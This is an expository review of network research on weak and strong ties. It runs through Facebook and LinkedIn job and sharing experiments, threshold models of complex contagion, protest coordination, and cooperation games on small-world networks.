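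Users who could see a friend's link in their feed shared it 0.191 percent of the time. Users from whom Facebook had hidden the link still shared it 0.025 percent of the time, having found it elsewhere. Seeing the link therefore made people about seven times as likely to share it. It also made them share it sooner, at a median of 6 hours after the friend instead of 20.

The researchers measured tie strength by interaction in the previous three months, including private messages, comments and appearances in the same photographs. They did not count mutual friends, because former classmates may have dozens in common and never speak. Users who saw a link from a friend who had commented on their posts three times were 2.83 times as likely to share it as users who saw one from a friend who had never commented. When the link was hidden from users' feeds, the ratio was 3.84, so much of the similarity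 in what close friends shared did not come from seeing each other's links in the feed.

Dividing one ratio by the other gives the effect on novelty. Seeing a link multiplied the chance of sharing it by a factor about a quarter smaller when the link came from the closer friend, because the user was more likely to have come across it anyway. Links from weak ties were more often ones that the user would not otherwise have passed on. But a close friend's link caused more additional sharing in absolute terms, so the stronger tie had the larger effect on this measure too.

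To compare how much weak and strong ties contributed in total, Bakshy and colleagues multiplied the effect of each kind of tie by the share of links that came from it. They counted a tie as strong if there had been even one interaction in three months, the definition most favorable to strong ties. Weak ties still accounted for far more of the spread than strong ties because there were so many of them.

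The experiment is strong evidence about information that is easy to share, such as a link, which takes one click to pass on and which people often need to see only once before sharing. The experiment is weaker evidence about bridges, because Bakshy and colleagues measured how much people interacted, not whether their friends knew each other.

### Jobs found through Facebook friends

Job searches are the classic test of whether information from weak ties is useful. The main gap in Granovetter's survey was that it left out contacts who had provided no help. Gee, Jones and Burke (2017) included these contacts in *Social networks and labor markets*, using data on 6 million Facebook users in the United States.

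Facebook does not record who helped whom find a job, so Facebook's *How strong and weak ties help you find a job* assumes that a friend might have helped if two people were already friends and one joined the same company more than a year after the other. The researchers measured the strength of the tie in the year before the second person started, using photo tags, posts on the friend's page and mutual friends. All three measures gave similar results.

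More than 90 percent of the friends who appeared to have helped someone find a job were weak ties, but most of everyone's Facebook friends were weak ties. An individual stronger tie was more likely to lead to a job than a weaker one.

Both findings can be true because people have many more acquaintances than close friends, as Donald Light pointed out in his objection to Granovetter. *Universal patterns in egocentric communication networks* (2023) finds in records of millions of people that they have a few strong ties and many weak ones, across several means of communication.

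The Facebook researchers suggest that job seekers broadcast their search to acquaintances, which takes no longer for two hundred people than for one, and save time-consuming personal requests for close friends.

Gee, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *The paradox of weak ties in 55 countries*, repeated the analysis with almost 17 million ties. In every country, people were more likely to end up at the workplace of a closer friend. Strong ties had a larger advantage in countries with more income inequality. For example, Tufts Now's *Which Facebook “friends” help most when looking for a job?* (2017) reports that a strong tie is twice as useful in South Africa as in Sweden. The comparison covers only 55 countries, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot show that inequality is the cause.

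A bigger problem is using a shared employer as a proxy for help in finding a job. If Ana and Ella trained as nurses together and live in the same town, they may well end up at the same hospital without either having mentioned it to the other. Close friends resemble each other more than acquaintances do, so these coincidences make strong ties look more helpful than they are. Requiring a year between the two start dates removes some of these coincidences but not all.

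### The LinkedIn experiments

The networking site LinkedIn suggests new connections to its members through a feature called People You May Know. Between 2015 and 2019, the company tested different versions of the feature's algorithm by randomly assigning members to them. Some versions led members to form more weak ties than others did. A team from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT later used the results to test Granovetter's theory.

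The 2015 test involved more than 4 million people and 19 million new ties. The 2019 tests involved more than 16 million people, who formed about 2 billion new ties, submitted more than 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs.

The researchers measured the strength of a tie by the number of messages two people exchanged after connecting and, separately, by the share of their combined connections that they had in common before connecting. The second measure is the same overlap that Onnela and colleagues calculated from phone calls. Much as the Facebook researchers did, they identified jobs that might have come through a tie by looking for people who joined a connection's company at least a year after the connection did.

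The researchers used only the differences in new ties that the random assignment had caused, because people who are looking for work make more connections, which would distort a simple comparison of members with many and few weak ties. For example, if one version of the algorithm led each member to form 0.2 more weak ties on average, and 2 more people in every 10,000 changed jobs, each additional weak tie would be responsible for 0.001 job changes. This method, known as instrumental variables, is sound only if the algorithm affects jobs solely through the new ties. That assumption is reasonable because LinkedIn did not alter its job recommendations or job search rankings as part of the tests.

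In the LinkedIn data, as in the Facebook data, an ordinary correlation showed that stronger ties were more likely to lead to jobs. The experimental estimates reversed this result. When tie strength was measured by messages, ties with the least interaction increased the chance of a job change the most and those with the most interaction increased it the least, with little difference in between. When it was measured by mutual connections, the chance of a job change rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, then fell.

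Ten mutual connections is a small overlap on LinkedIn, where members often have hundreds of connections. If two members have 500 each and share ten, they share about 1 percent of their combined connections. The best new ties were therefore nearly bridges. A likely explanation is that a stranger has no reason to help and nobody to vouch for the job seeker, while someone with the same contacts has heard of the same jobs. The experiments did not test either part of this explanation.

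The result for mutual connections is more reliable than the result for message counts, because the researchers could measure mutual connections before a tie formed. They could count messages only afterwards, when the two people had already chosen how much to talk.

The experiments show what happens when people add a connection, so they do not show that the Facebook researchers were wrong about close friends. An algorithm can introduce Ella to a stranger or a friend of a friend, but it cannot assign her a best friend. The "strong" ties in the experiments were new connections on a professional site, and most were probably not much like a friendship of twenty years. Whether an existing close friend is more helpful than an existing acquaintance still has to be studied with correlational data, in which a pattern may be a coincidence.

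Members were also free to ignore the suggestions, so the estimates apply best to people who use them. Those who saw the suggestions were slightly younger than other members and looked for work more actively.

The team presented its findings as support for the weak-tie theory, with revisions, whereas Neal lists them among results that contradict the original prediction. They disagree mostly about what that prediction was. The experiments support the claim that acquaintances are more useful than close contacts when people add new ties, but the inverted U contradicts the claim that the weaker a tie is, the better.

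Weak ties also led people to apply for more jobs, as expected if acquaintances pass on news of vacancies. Additional weak ties produced more applications than strong ones in industries that rely heavily on information technology and software, use more robots, or allow more people to work from home, while strong ties produced more in industries with less software and fewer robots. The researchers compared applications here because the 2019 tests were too recent for them to follow people into new jobs, so it is not known whether the same division holds for the jobs people get.

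## Behaviour that needs encouragement from several people

A job seeker needs to hear about a vacancy only once, but Granovetter's 1973 claim covered more than news. He wrote that "whatever is to be diffused" will reach more people, and travel further, through weak ties than through strong ones. Taken literally, that includes behaviour such as joining a strike, buying untested farm machinery or getting an unconventional haircut, which people can know about for years without doing themselves.

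### Thresholds

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) supplied the threshold, the main tool for studying the gap between hearing about a behaviour and acting on it. A person's threshold is the number of participants at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter counted participants in the whole group, while later researchers often count only a person's own contacts.

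Centola and Macy call something that spreads a simple contagion if contact with one person can be enough to pass it on, and a complex contagion if it takes contact with two or more. They count different people, not repeated exposures. If a cold has a 10 percent chance of spreading each time you meet an infected friend, five meetings raise the chance to 41 percent, but the cold is still a simple contagion because that one friend can be enough to infect you. But if Farid's threshold for buying a new machine is two people, Ella can't persuade him alone, even if she praises hers every week.

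Centola and Macy give several reasons why people might wait for a second or third contact. A strike is safer and more likely to succeed when more people join. A surprising story is more believable from two people than from one, especially if the first is a distant acquaintance. Someone who dresses oddly risks ridicule if nobody else dresses that way. Excitement also builds in a crowd.

A person's threshold for adopting a behaviour can be the number of their contacts who have adopted it or the share who have. The difference matters when people who have not adopted also exert influence. Someone deciding whether to stop dropping litter may be influenced by neighbours who still do it, so extra contacts who litter make the change harder. If the threshold were a number, those extra contacts would have no effect.

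### A ring of sixteen people

The standard model places people in a ring, where each person knows the two nearest on each side. Suppose there are sixteen people, numbered in order, and everyone has a threshold of two. Persons 1 and 2 have already adopted a new behaviour. Persons 3 and 16 each know both of them, so they adopt it next. Person 4 then follows persons 2 and 3, person 15 follows persons 16 and 1, and after seven rounds everyone has adopted the behaviour.

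Shared contacts keep this process going, even though they make local ties poor sources of news. Person 1 could have told person 3 anything that person 2 does, but person 3 adopts the behaviour only after seeing both of them adopt it.

Adding a long tie between person 2 and person 10 would let a rumour cross the ring at once and spread from both places. The new behaviour could not cross on that tie, because person 10 would know only one adopter. Starting a second outbreak there takes three long ties. For example, if person 9 knows persons 1 and 2, and person 10 knows person 2, then person 9 adopts first, and person 10 adopts next because they know persons 2 and 9. Centola and Macy call such a connection a bridge, and the number of ties in it the bridge's width. Width makes no difference to a rumour, which can cross on a single tie.

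Long ties can also do harm if they replace local ones. Suppose person 5 loses touch with person 7 and meets person 10 instead, while person 14 loses touch with person 12 and meets person 9. The behaviour spreads as before until it reaches person 6 on one side and person 13 on the other, then stops. Persons 7 to 12 never adopt, even though each of them knows exactly one adopter. A rumour would reach all six in the next round. (Replacing only one of the two ties would slow the spread without stopping it, since the behaviour could still arrive from the other direction.)

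This ring is unusually fragile because it has no local ties to spare. The bridges between neighbouring groups are three ties wide, the minimum for a threshold of two. If everyone knew five people on each side, the bridges would have fifteen ties, and people could swap some of them for long ties without blocking the spread.

Centola and Macy tested this with simulations of 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. With a threshold of two, replacing a very small share of local ties with random ones had no effect. Replacing more made the behaviour spread faster, until about 10 percent of ties were random. Beyond that, it hardly spread. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3 percent. In every run, the behaviour reached either at least 99 percent of people or less than 1 percent. When each person had 48 neighbours, random ties helped at low thresholds but only hindered the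 spread once the threshold was above sixteen.

The simulations in "Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties" (2007) show that a moderate number of long ties can speed up complex contagions. Long ties hinder the spread when thresholds are high or when they replace too many local ties.

### Wide bridges and strong ties

These results don't depend on how close the people are, since every tie in the ring has the same influence. Centola and Macy added tie strength in a separate simulation, in which a random tie had half the influence of a local one. One close friend or two acquaintances could then persuade a person with a threshold of one, so even a behaviour with that threshold spread like a complex contagion.

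*Complex contagions* (2022) explains that strong ties tend to form wide bridges because a person's close friends know each other. But wide bridges can also cover long distances, according to the same review, for example between groups of friends on social media. Long ties can therefore carry a complex contagion if several of them connect the same two groups.

Such a bridge may work in only one direction. In the earlier example with three long ties, suppose person 10 knows person 3 instead of person 2. Once persons 1, 2 and 3 have adopted, persons 9 and 10 follow. But if the behaviour starts on the side of persons 9 and 10, it cannot spread to persons 1, 2 and 3, because each of them has only one contact there. In *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) find that most long ties able to carry complex contagions work mainly one way, and that the imbalance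 grows with the length of the tie.

Tschofenig and Guilbeault also use their model to explain why moderately weak ties were the most useful in the LinkedIn experiments. Their explanation works only if job changes spread like a behaviour people copy from several contacts. A simpler explanation, without that assumption, is that complete strangers rarely help and close contacts know of the same jobs as the job seeker.

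### Centola's online experiment

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola tested the argument with 1,528 volunteers in an online health community. Each volunteer had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and could not choose or add others. In each of six trials, Centola randomly divided the volunteers between two networks of equal size, each with 98 to 144 people. In one network, people's buddies were often buddies of each other, as on the ring, while in the other the ties were random.

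Each trial began with one person who had joined a health forum. Whenever somebody else joined, their buddies got an e-mail about it. On average, about 54 percent of people in the clustered networks joined, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and the behaviour spread about four times as fast. People were more likely to join after a second notice than after one.

The volunteers were strangers with the same number of contacts in both networks, so close friendships and differences in the number of contacts cannot explain the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the value of clustering, but it did not test the effect of tie strength.

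The volunteers' thresholds were not strict. Each network started with only one adopter, so the next person to join must have done so after hearing from a single buddy. If everyone had needed two, nobody would have joined. The volunteers were more willing to join after more notices, which is a weaker condition than the one in the ring model.

### When one contact is sometimes enough

The main mathematical reply to Centola and Macy is based on that difference. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) keep the threshold of two but allow people to adopt occasionally when they know only one adopter. They point out that real people often do this. In the studies they reviewed, an adopter beyond the first raised the adoption rate less than fivefold, whereas under a strict threshold of two the rate would jump from zero to one.

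A ring of 10,000 people with two adjacent adopters shows why a small probability is enough. When everyone is tied to the people one and two places away, the behaviour gains one person on each side per round and takes about 5,000 rounds to reach everyone. If random ties replace all the ties between people two places apart, everyone keeps their two next-door neighbours and has, on average, two long ties. Under a strict threshold, the behaviour would then almost certainly not spread beyond the first two adopters.

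Suppose instead that a person next to one adopter on the ring has a 5 percent chance of adopting in each round. The behaviour then advances on each side only once every 20 rounds on average. After about 700 rounds there are about 70 adopters, with about 140 long ties to random places in the ring. By then two of these ties probably lead to the same person, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. That person has two adopting contacts, adopts at once, and starts a new outbreak far from the first.

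The process then accelerates. When the number of adopters doubles, their long ties also double, but the pairs of long ties that meet at the same person increase about fourfold. By a rough calculation, the total time is a little over 1,000 rounds, about a fifth of the time on the original ring.

Eckles and colleagues proved the general result. If *n* is the number of people and *q* is the chance of adopting after one contact, the spreading time on the rewired ring grows roughly in proportion to √*n*/*q*, compared with *n*/2 on the original. With four times as many people, spreading takes four times as long on the original ring but only about twice as long on the rewired one. In simulations with 1,000 people, the rewired ring was faster once *q* exceeded 0.0074.

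The reply does not apply to every small change to a network. If people adopt after one contact only when that contact is a next-door neighbour, replacing a few local ties with long ones slows the spread, because each break causes a delay and there are too few long ties for more than one to reach the same person. However, adding long ties to a ring while keeping all its local ties speeds up the spread even with a strict threshold. The harm in Centola and Macy's model therefore comes from losing local ties, provided that contacts who have not adopted exert no influence.

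Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges. They started with two adjacent adopters and set *q* at 5 percent. In all five sets of networks, replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones shortened the average time the behaviour took to reach 90 percent of people. Adding random ties also sped up the spread more than adding ties between people who already had mutual contacts. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 percent more ties at random sped it up more than adding 25 percent more between people with mutual contacts.

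The most important assumption here is that people get a fresh chance to adopt in every round and do not change their minds. Someone with one adopter among their contacts will therefore eventually adopt, and the threshold only delays them. Centola and Macy had also tried thresholds with some randomness, and random ties still slowed and eventually blocked the spread. But people in that simulation could also drop the behaviour, and were more likely to do so when few of their contacts supported it. Long ties may therefore help more with a vaccination, which nobody can undo, than with a diet, which people can abandon. We cannot estimate from either model how many people will never act on a single example, however long they wait.

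### Measuring people's thresholds

In *A behavioral reinvestigation of the effect of long ties on social contagions* (2025, later revised), Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues studied this question by giving 399 online participants a choice between a certain 100 points and a "product", which was a draw from an urn of 40 balls. A blue ball was worth 300 points and an orange ball nothing, and the points could earn participants real money.

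In six of the seven products, participants could see the colours of all, three-quarters or half of the balls, and either 90 or 50 percent of the visible balls were blue. In the seventh, the researchers hid all the colours, so participants had no idea of the odds.

For each product, participants said whether they would choose it if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers did. They were aware that some peers might know more about the odds than they did. About 90 percent of the answers fitted a threshold, meaning that a person who would choose a product if a certain number of peers did would also choose it if more did.

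Uncertainty raised the thresholds. For the urns with mostly blue balls and no hidden colours, people who were willing to adopt needed an average of 7.5 percent of their peers to do so first. When all the colours were hidden, the average was 62.9 percent, or about two and a half peers out of four, and many more people refused to adopt at all. Thresholds also varied widely among people facing the same product. More cautious people tended to have higher thresholds, and for every product, some people would adopt after one peer or none.

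The researchers assigned these measured thresholds at random to 399 simulated people in a ring, each with four contacts. They started each run with two adjacent adopters and gradually replaced local ties with long ones. They also used the thresholds in real networks, including 76 friendship networks from American schools, and replaced 10 percent of the ties. The table gives the change in the final share of adopters for the products with mostly blue balls and for the one with every colour hidden.

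| Balls with hidden colours | Ring, after full rewiring | School networks, after 10% rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | +62 points | +0.2 points |
| A quarter | +79 points | +0.6 points |
| Half | +32 points | +2.9 points |
| All | 0 points | +1.7 points |

The gains on the ring are so large partly because a ring is easy to block. If two people side by side refuse, nobody beyond them hears from an adopter on that side unless a long tie reaches past them. Real networks already contain long ties, so adding a few more makes much less difference.

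Long ties did not clearly reduce adoption of any product. One of the twelve results for real networks was negative, at −0.07 points in Indian villages, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. But when Lazzaro and colleagues included only people who would adopt only if at least two peers had, long ties hindered the spread, as Centola and Macy had predicted.

Long ties also did little when few people had low thresholds. With half the colours hidden, fully rewiring the ring raised adoption by 74 points in a population of the least cautious third of participants, but by only 4 points in a population of the most cautious. When the urns had equal numbers of visible blue and orange balls, the behaviour barely spread with or without long ties.

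When every colour was hidden, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Rewiring the ring left the number of adopters about the same but changed who adopted. Long ties disrupted the local support that more hesitant people needed, but also reached distant people who needed little or no support.

Some of the apparent encouragement in these simulations is information. Participants who would have chosen the product even if none of their peers had adopted it still had to wait in the simulation until one contact did. For these participants, long ties only spread the news that the product exists, which is the role Granovetter originally proposed for such ties.

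The thresholds also come from choices about small gambles among anonymous peers, so participants did not risk a friend's disapproval or jail. Because everyone had exactly four peers, the researchers could not tell whether people were responding to the number of adopting peers or to their share. Peers who had not adopted seem to have mattered too. For nearly every product, people who learned that none of their peers had chosen it were less likely to choose it than a comparison group who learned nothing about their peers.

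### Joining a protest

In all these models, people respond to what others have already done. But protesters often have to decide beforehand, so turnout depends on what each expects the others to do. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) models this as a game in which people use their ties to tell each other how willing they are to join. Each person joins only if certain that total turnout will reach their threshold.

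In a hypothetical group of four, Lena, Marco, Nadia and Omar would each join a protest if at least three people took part, including themselves. Their ties form a square, in which Lena and Nadia both know Marco and Omar, but Lena does not know Nadia and Marco does not know Omar. Lena knows that she, Marco and Omar are all willing to join a group of three.

But Lena cannot be sure that Marco will come. He does not know about Omar, and for all Lena knows, Nadia has told him that she would never protest. If so, Marco would know of only one other willing person, Lena, and would stay at home. Everyone faces the same problem, so nobody protests, although all four would have been happy to.

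If one tie is moved so that Lena, Marco and Nadia all know each other and Omar knows only Nadia, the network still has four ties. The first three now know that all of them are willing, know that the others know it, and so on without limit. Game theorists call this common knowledge. The three protest, and Omar, who has heard only from Nadia, stays at home.

The closed triangle, which Granovetter considered wasteful for spreading news, makes the protest possible. Chwe's later paper *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000) finds that a network helps people coordinate by letting later joiners learn about earlier ones and by creating common knowledge among people who join at the same stage.

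Common knowledge can also make a protest less fragile. In a group of thirty people, with two at each threshold from 1 to 15, the two with a threshold of 1 will start alone, and the others can follow in turn. If those two have a threshold of 2 instead, and information passes only one way down a line, nobody will start. But if two people with a threshold of 2 can talk to each other, they can start together.

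Chwe then compared local and scattered ties in simulations. He placed people at random on a square map and drew each person's contacts either mainly from the three nearest people or mainly from the whole population. Information about willingness travelled one step further in each round. When thresholds were low, local ties produced protests sooner, because a few people who all know each other can quickly establish that enough of them are willing. When thresholds were high, scattered ties did better, because many people have to learn about one another and scattered ties bring more of them within a few steps.

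This seems to contradict Centola and Macy's finding that long ties become less useful as thresholds rise, but only because the two models define thresholds differently. In Centola and Macy's model, a person with a high threshold acts only after many of their own contacts have acted, which requires a dense local group. In Chwe's, that person acts only if the whole protest will be large, and people can pass on news of who is willing to join. Someone who will join only if five hundred others do therefore needs news from the other side of town as well as close-knit ties.

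Chwe calls the local ties "strong" and the scattered ones "weak", but the simulation varies only whom people know, not how close they are. Closeness probably matters too. Telling an acquaintance about plans for an illegal protest can be dangerous, and an acquaintance's promise to come may be less reliable than a friend's. Chwe cites Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, as evidence that strong ties to other activists encourage people to take part and weak ties do not. This fits the model, but trust or loyalty could explain it equally well.

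The protesters in Chwe's model want to join once they are sure that enough others will come, whereas players of a donation game always do better by defecting.

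## Long links and cooperation within one population

If a cooperator and a defector have equally cooperative contacts, the defector earns more. Cooperation can therefore last only if cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that this can happen without memory, punishment or foresight, because people copy their neighbours.

*Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2007) describes a model in which Nowak and May placed players on a square grid. In each round, every player played a prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour, then copied the strategy of whoever had earned the most among those neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned *T* (the temptation to defect), and all other payoffs were 0.

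Suppose everyone has eight neighbours, *T* is 1.5, and a large block of cooperators meets a large block of defectors along a straight border. Cooperators inside their block earn 8, and those on the border earn 5. Defectors on the border have three cooperating neighbours, so they earn 4.5. The border cooperators see the 8 earned behind them and keep cooperating, while the border defectors see the 5 and switch to cooperating. Defectors do better where the border is ragged, because they have more cooperators to exploit. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 12, and all eight neighbours start defecting too.

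Cooperators can form groups even in a network with no clustering, where nobody's contacts know each other. On a ring where everyone has two contacts, for example, neighboring cooperators can protect one another.

### Counting payoffs on a ring

Suppose a long run of cooperators borders a long run of defectors on such a ring. In the donation game, the total payoffs near the border are:

| | Inner cooperator | Boundary cooperator | Boundary defector | Inner defector |
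|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In general** | 2*b* − 2*c* | *b* − 2*c* | *b* | 0 |
| **With *b* = 3, *c* = 1** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The boundary defector earns three times as much as the cooperator next door, but under death-birth updating the two never compete to be copied. If the boundary defector reconsiders, it chooses between the boundary cooperator, who earns 1, and an inner defector, who earns 0. If the boundary cooperator reconsiders, it chooses between an inner cooperator, who earns 4, and the boundary defector, who earns 3. The cooperating neighbor earns more in both cases. In general the difference is *b* − 2*c*, which is positive when *b*/*c* is more than 2.

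Cooperators do worse than defectors when there are only one or two cooperators. A lone cooperator earns −2, and a pair earn 1 each while the defectors beside them earn 3. Cooperators are also at a disadvantage when only one or two defectors are left, because each defector has so many cooperators to exploit. On a large ring, the many steps in between favour cooperation and outweigh these few. The exact critical ratio on a ring of *N* people is 2(*N* − 2)/(*N* − 4), which is about 2.04 for a hundred people and 2.67 for ten, compared with about 25 for the two groups of friends.

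### Why fewer contacts help

Ohtsuki and colleagues extended the calculation to networks in which everyone has *k* contacts, and found that selection favours cooperation if *b*/*c* is greater than *k*. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete to be copied by the same person. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other contacts than the defector has. The cooperator gains *b* from that extra contact and gives up *kc* by helping all *k* of its contacts, so it has the higher payoff if *b* is greater than *kc*.

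The derivation assumes death-birth updating, weak selection, a fixed network and a population much larger than *k*. It is exact for a large ring but only approximate for other networks, where a cluster of cooperators can break into pieces. In simulations with 100 and 500 people, the rule also worked fairly well when people had different numbers of contacts and *k* was the average. However, a ratio slightly above *k* was not always enough. If people may also keep their old behaviour when they reconsider, the ratio has to exceed *k* + 2.

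The rule depends on how many contacts people have, not on how far their ties reach. In a large population, a grid and a random network have the same critical ratio if everyone has four contacts in both.

### Adding a shortcut

Suppose people 1 to 9 on a large ring cooperate, everyone else defects, and a new tie connects person 5, in the middle of the cluster, with person 50. Person 5 now also helps person 50, who gives nothing back, so person 5's payoff drops from 4 to 3 while person 50's rises from 0 to 3.

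Let each person's score be 1 plus a tenth of their total payoff. If person 50 reconsiders, they have a 39 percent chance of copying person 5's cooperation. If person 5 reconsiders, they have a 32 percent chance of copying person 50's defection. Both probabilities were zero before the shortcut, and both would be 33 percent if payoffs had no effect.

If person 50 switches to cooperating, the long tie continues to help because person 5 cooperates too. Person 50 then earns 0, compared with −2 for a lone cooperator elsewhere on the ring, so persons 49 and 51 are as likely to copy person 50 as to copy the defectors on their other sides.

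If person 5 switches to defection instead, they earn 6 by exploiting persons 4 and 6, and person 4 has a 53 percent chance of copying the defection at the next opportunity. But person 5 still has two cooperating contacts and has a 69 percent chance of returning to cooperation when they reconsider. The shortcut therefore lets each behaviour spread to people who had been following the other, but they may switch back.

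The two people with a shortcut are also better starting points for cooperation than anyone else on the ring. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that, under weak selection, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population if it has more neighbours.

One shortcut hardly changes the average number of contacts on a large ring. But if everyone gets one, *k* rises from 2 to 3, and a ratio of 3 is no longer enough. If people with four contacts each replace local ties with long ones and still have four, the critical ratio stays at about 4. Complex contagions showed the opposite pattern, in which adding long ties to a ring sped up the spread and losing local ones hindered it. A cooperator gives something up for every contact, whereas an extra contact takes nothing from someone deciding whether to join a strike.

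### Simulations on small-world networks

Most simulations use stronger selection and other update rules, and in those the reach of ties does matter. Researchers usually run them on small-world networks, where most ties are local but a few long ones make distances short. Many also use Nowak and May's payoffs, in which a larger *T* makes cooperation harder. *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) uses a formula that converts the payoffs of such games into an equivalent *b*/*c*, so that they can be compared with the donation game. For Nowak and May's payoffs it gives (*T* + 1)/(*T* − 1), so a *T* of 1.2 is equivalent to a ratio of 11, and a *T* of 1.7 to about 3.9.

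In one early study, cooperation was lowest with a moderate number of long ties. Abramson and Kuperman (2001), in *Social games in a social network*, moved some of the ties on a ring to random places and let players copy their best-paid contact. When they moved about a tenth of the ties, nearly 40 percent of players defected, compared with about 20 percent on more regular or more random networks. They suggested that a few long ties break up compact groups of cooperators and expose them to more defectors, while many long ties let the cooperators reconnect. But when players had six contacts instead of four, the same share of long ties slightly reduced defection, which this explanation could not account for.

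Masuda and Aihara (2003), in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, used the same copying rule but gave everyone eight contacts, however many ties they moved. At a *T* of 1.7, moving more ties always reduced the number of cooperators, but the population also settled sooner. Long ties also sped up the spread of defection when the temptation was high, so whether faster spread helps cooperation depends on the payoffs. Masuda and Aihara considered small-world networks the best compromise, because they had nearly as many cooperators as a purely local network and settled much sooner.

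Cooperators did well on the local network at an equivalent *b*/*c* of 3.9, even though each player had eight contacts (*k* = 8). The rule that *b*/*c* must exceed *k* therefore does not hold for players who always copy the neighbour with the highest payoff.

Adding ties instead of moving them can produce the opposite of Abramson and Kuperman's result. In *Random topologies and the emergence of cooperation*, Vilone, Sánchez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2010) started with a ring where everyone had two contacts and half the players cooperated. Without shortcuts, only about 14 percent ended up cooperating. A defector next to a cluster of cooperators earns *T*, which is more than the 1 earned by the cooperator at the cluster's edge, so no defector has a reason to switch. But if a shortcut connects a defector deep in a block of defectors to a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours, that cooperator earns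 2, and the defector starts cooperating too.

Cooperation rose sharply at about two shortcuts per person. It stayed high up to about 20 shortcuts per person when *T* was 1.25 and about 200 when *T* was 1.05, then disappeared as the population approached the point where everyone knew everyone. Vilone and colleagues attributed the high levels to people with unusually many contacts. A person's payoff in the model is the total from all their contacts, so a well-connected cooperator can earn a lot, and many people copy them. Few of a person's contacts knew each other in these networks, so this mechanism does not depend on clustering.

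When each player on the ring started with four contacts, about 96 percent of players cooperated without any shortcuts. A few shortcuts reduced cooperation because they gave some cooperators a defector with a higher payoff to copy, but a larger number restored it. This agrees with Abramson and Kuperman's result for four contacts. The first few shortcuts therefore increase cooperation where cooperators had been unable to spread, but reduce it where most players already cooperated.

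In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*, Fu, Liu and Wang (2007) attached every shortcut to at least one of a chosen set of well-connected people. Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of these well-connected people.

Vukov and colleagues limited everyone to five contacts and averaged the payoffs, which removes most of the advantage of being well connected. Players compared themselves with one random contact and occasionally copied someone who was doing worse. On a ring where each player had four contacts and almost never made that mistake, cooperators died out as soon as *T* exceeded 1. They could survive if the added ties numbered more than about 4 percent of the original ties.

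In *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2012), Cameron and Cintrón-Arias used death-birth updating and the donation game, with a *b*/*c* of 6 and four contacts on average. The median share of cooperators was 79 percent on the local ring, 68 percent with a tenth of the ties moved, and 66 percent with all moved. Long ties reduced cooperation even though *b*/*c* was well above *k*. However, selection was fairly strong, and moving the ties also gave people unequal numbers of contacts.

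| Simulation | Players | Starting contacts | Long ties | Copying rule | Payoffs | More long ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson and Kuperman | 1,000 | 4 | Replace local ones | Best-paid contact | *T* = 1.2 | Cooperation falls, then recovers |
| Masuda and Aihara | 3,600 | 8 | Replace local ones | Best-paid contact | *T* = 1.7 | Cooperation falls |
| Vilone and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | Added | Best-paid contact | *T* = 1.05 or 1.25 | Cooperation rises, then disappears |
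| Vilone and colleagues | 1,000 | 4 | Added | Best-paid contact | *T* = 1.05 | Cooperation falls, recovers, then disappears |
| Vukov and colleagues | 100,000 or more | 4 | Added, at most one each | Random contact, with mistakes | *T* near 1 | Cooperators and defectors coexist more widely |
| Cameron and Cintrón-Arias | 1,000 | 4 | Replace local ones | Death-birth | *b*/*c* = 6 | Cooperation falls |

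### How much depends on the update rule

Vilone and colleagues also tried a rule under which players pick a random contact and copy that contact only if its payoff is higher, with a probability that depends on the difference. Cooperation was lower than under copying the best, but it was again highest at an intermediate number of shortcuts. The result holds under both rules, although neither lets players copy a contact with a lower payoff.

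Other changes to the model affect cooperation more. In Nowak and May's model everyone updates at the same moment, and Vukov and colleagues note that cooperation drops drastically if players update one at a time or sometimes make mistakes. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, point out that death-birth and birth-death updating, which affect cooperation so differently, differ only in whether the death or the birth comes first. They find this troubling, since births and deaths in nature do not strictly alternate. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, proved that under birth-death updating, weak selection never favours cooperation on a network where everyone has the same number of contacts, even if the cooperators begin in a cluster.

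Allen and colleagues compared four rules and found that cooperation can win only if payoffs affect the second step, when the contacts of a randomly chosen individual compete, rather than the first, when the whole population competes to be chosen.

Recent simulations are just as sensitive to how players update their strategies. In *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026), changing the update rule shifts the temptation to defect at which cooperation collapses. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) reports that the level of cooperation depends on the details of updating even on random networks where everyone has the same number of contacts. Unless people copy one another in roughly the way a simulation assumes, we therefore can't use it to learn whether long ties help cooperation.

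### Experiments on fixed networks

In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, Cassar (2007) ran laboratory games with 18 players who had four contacts on average. In a coordination game, where people do best by matching their contacts, players chose the most rewarding option significantly more often on small-world networks than on local or random ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was lowest on the small-world networks.

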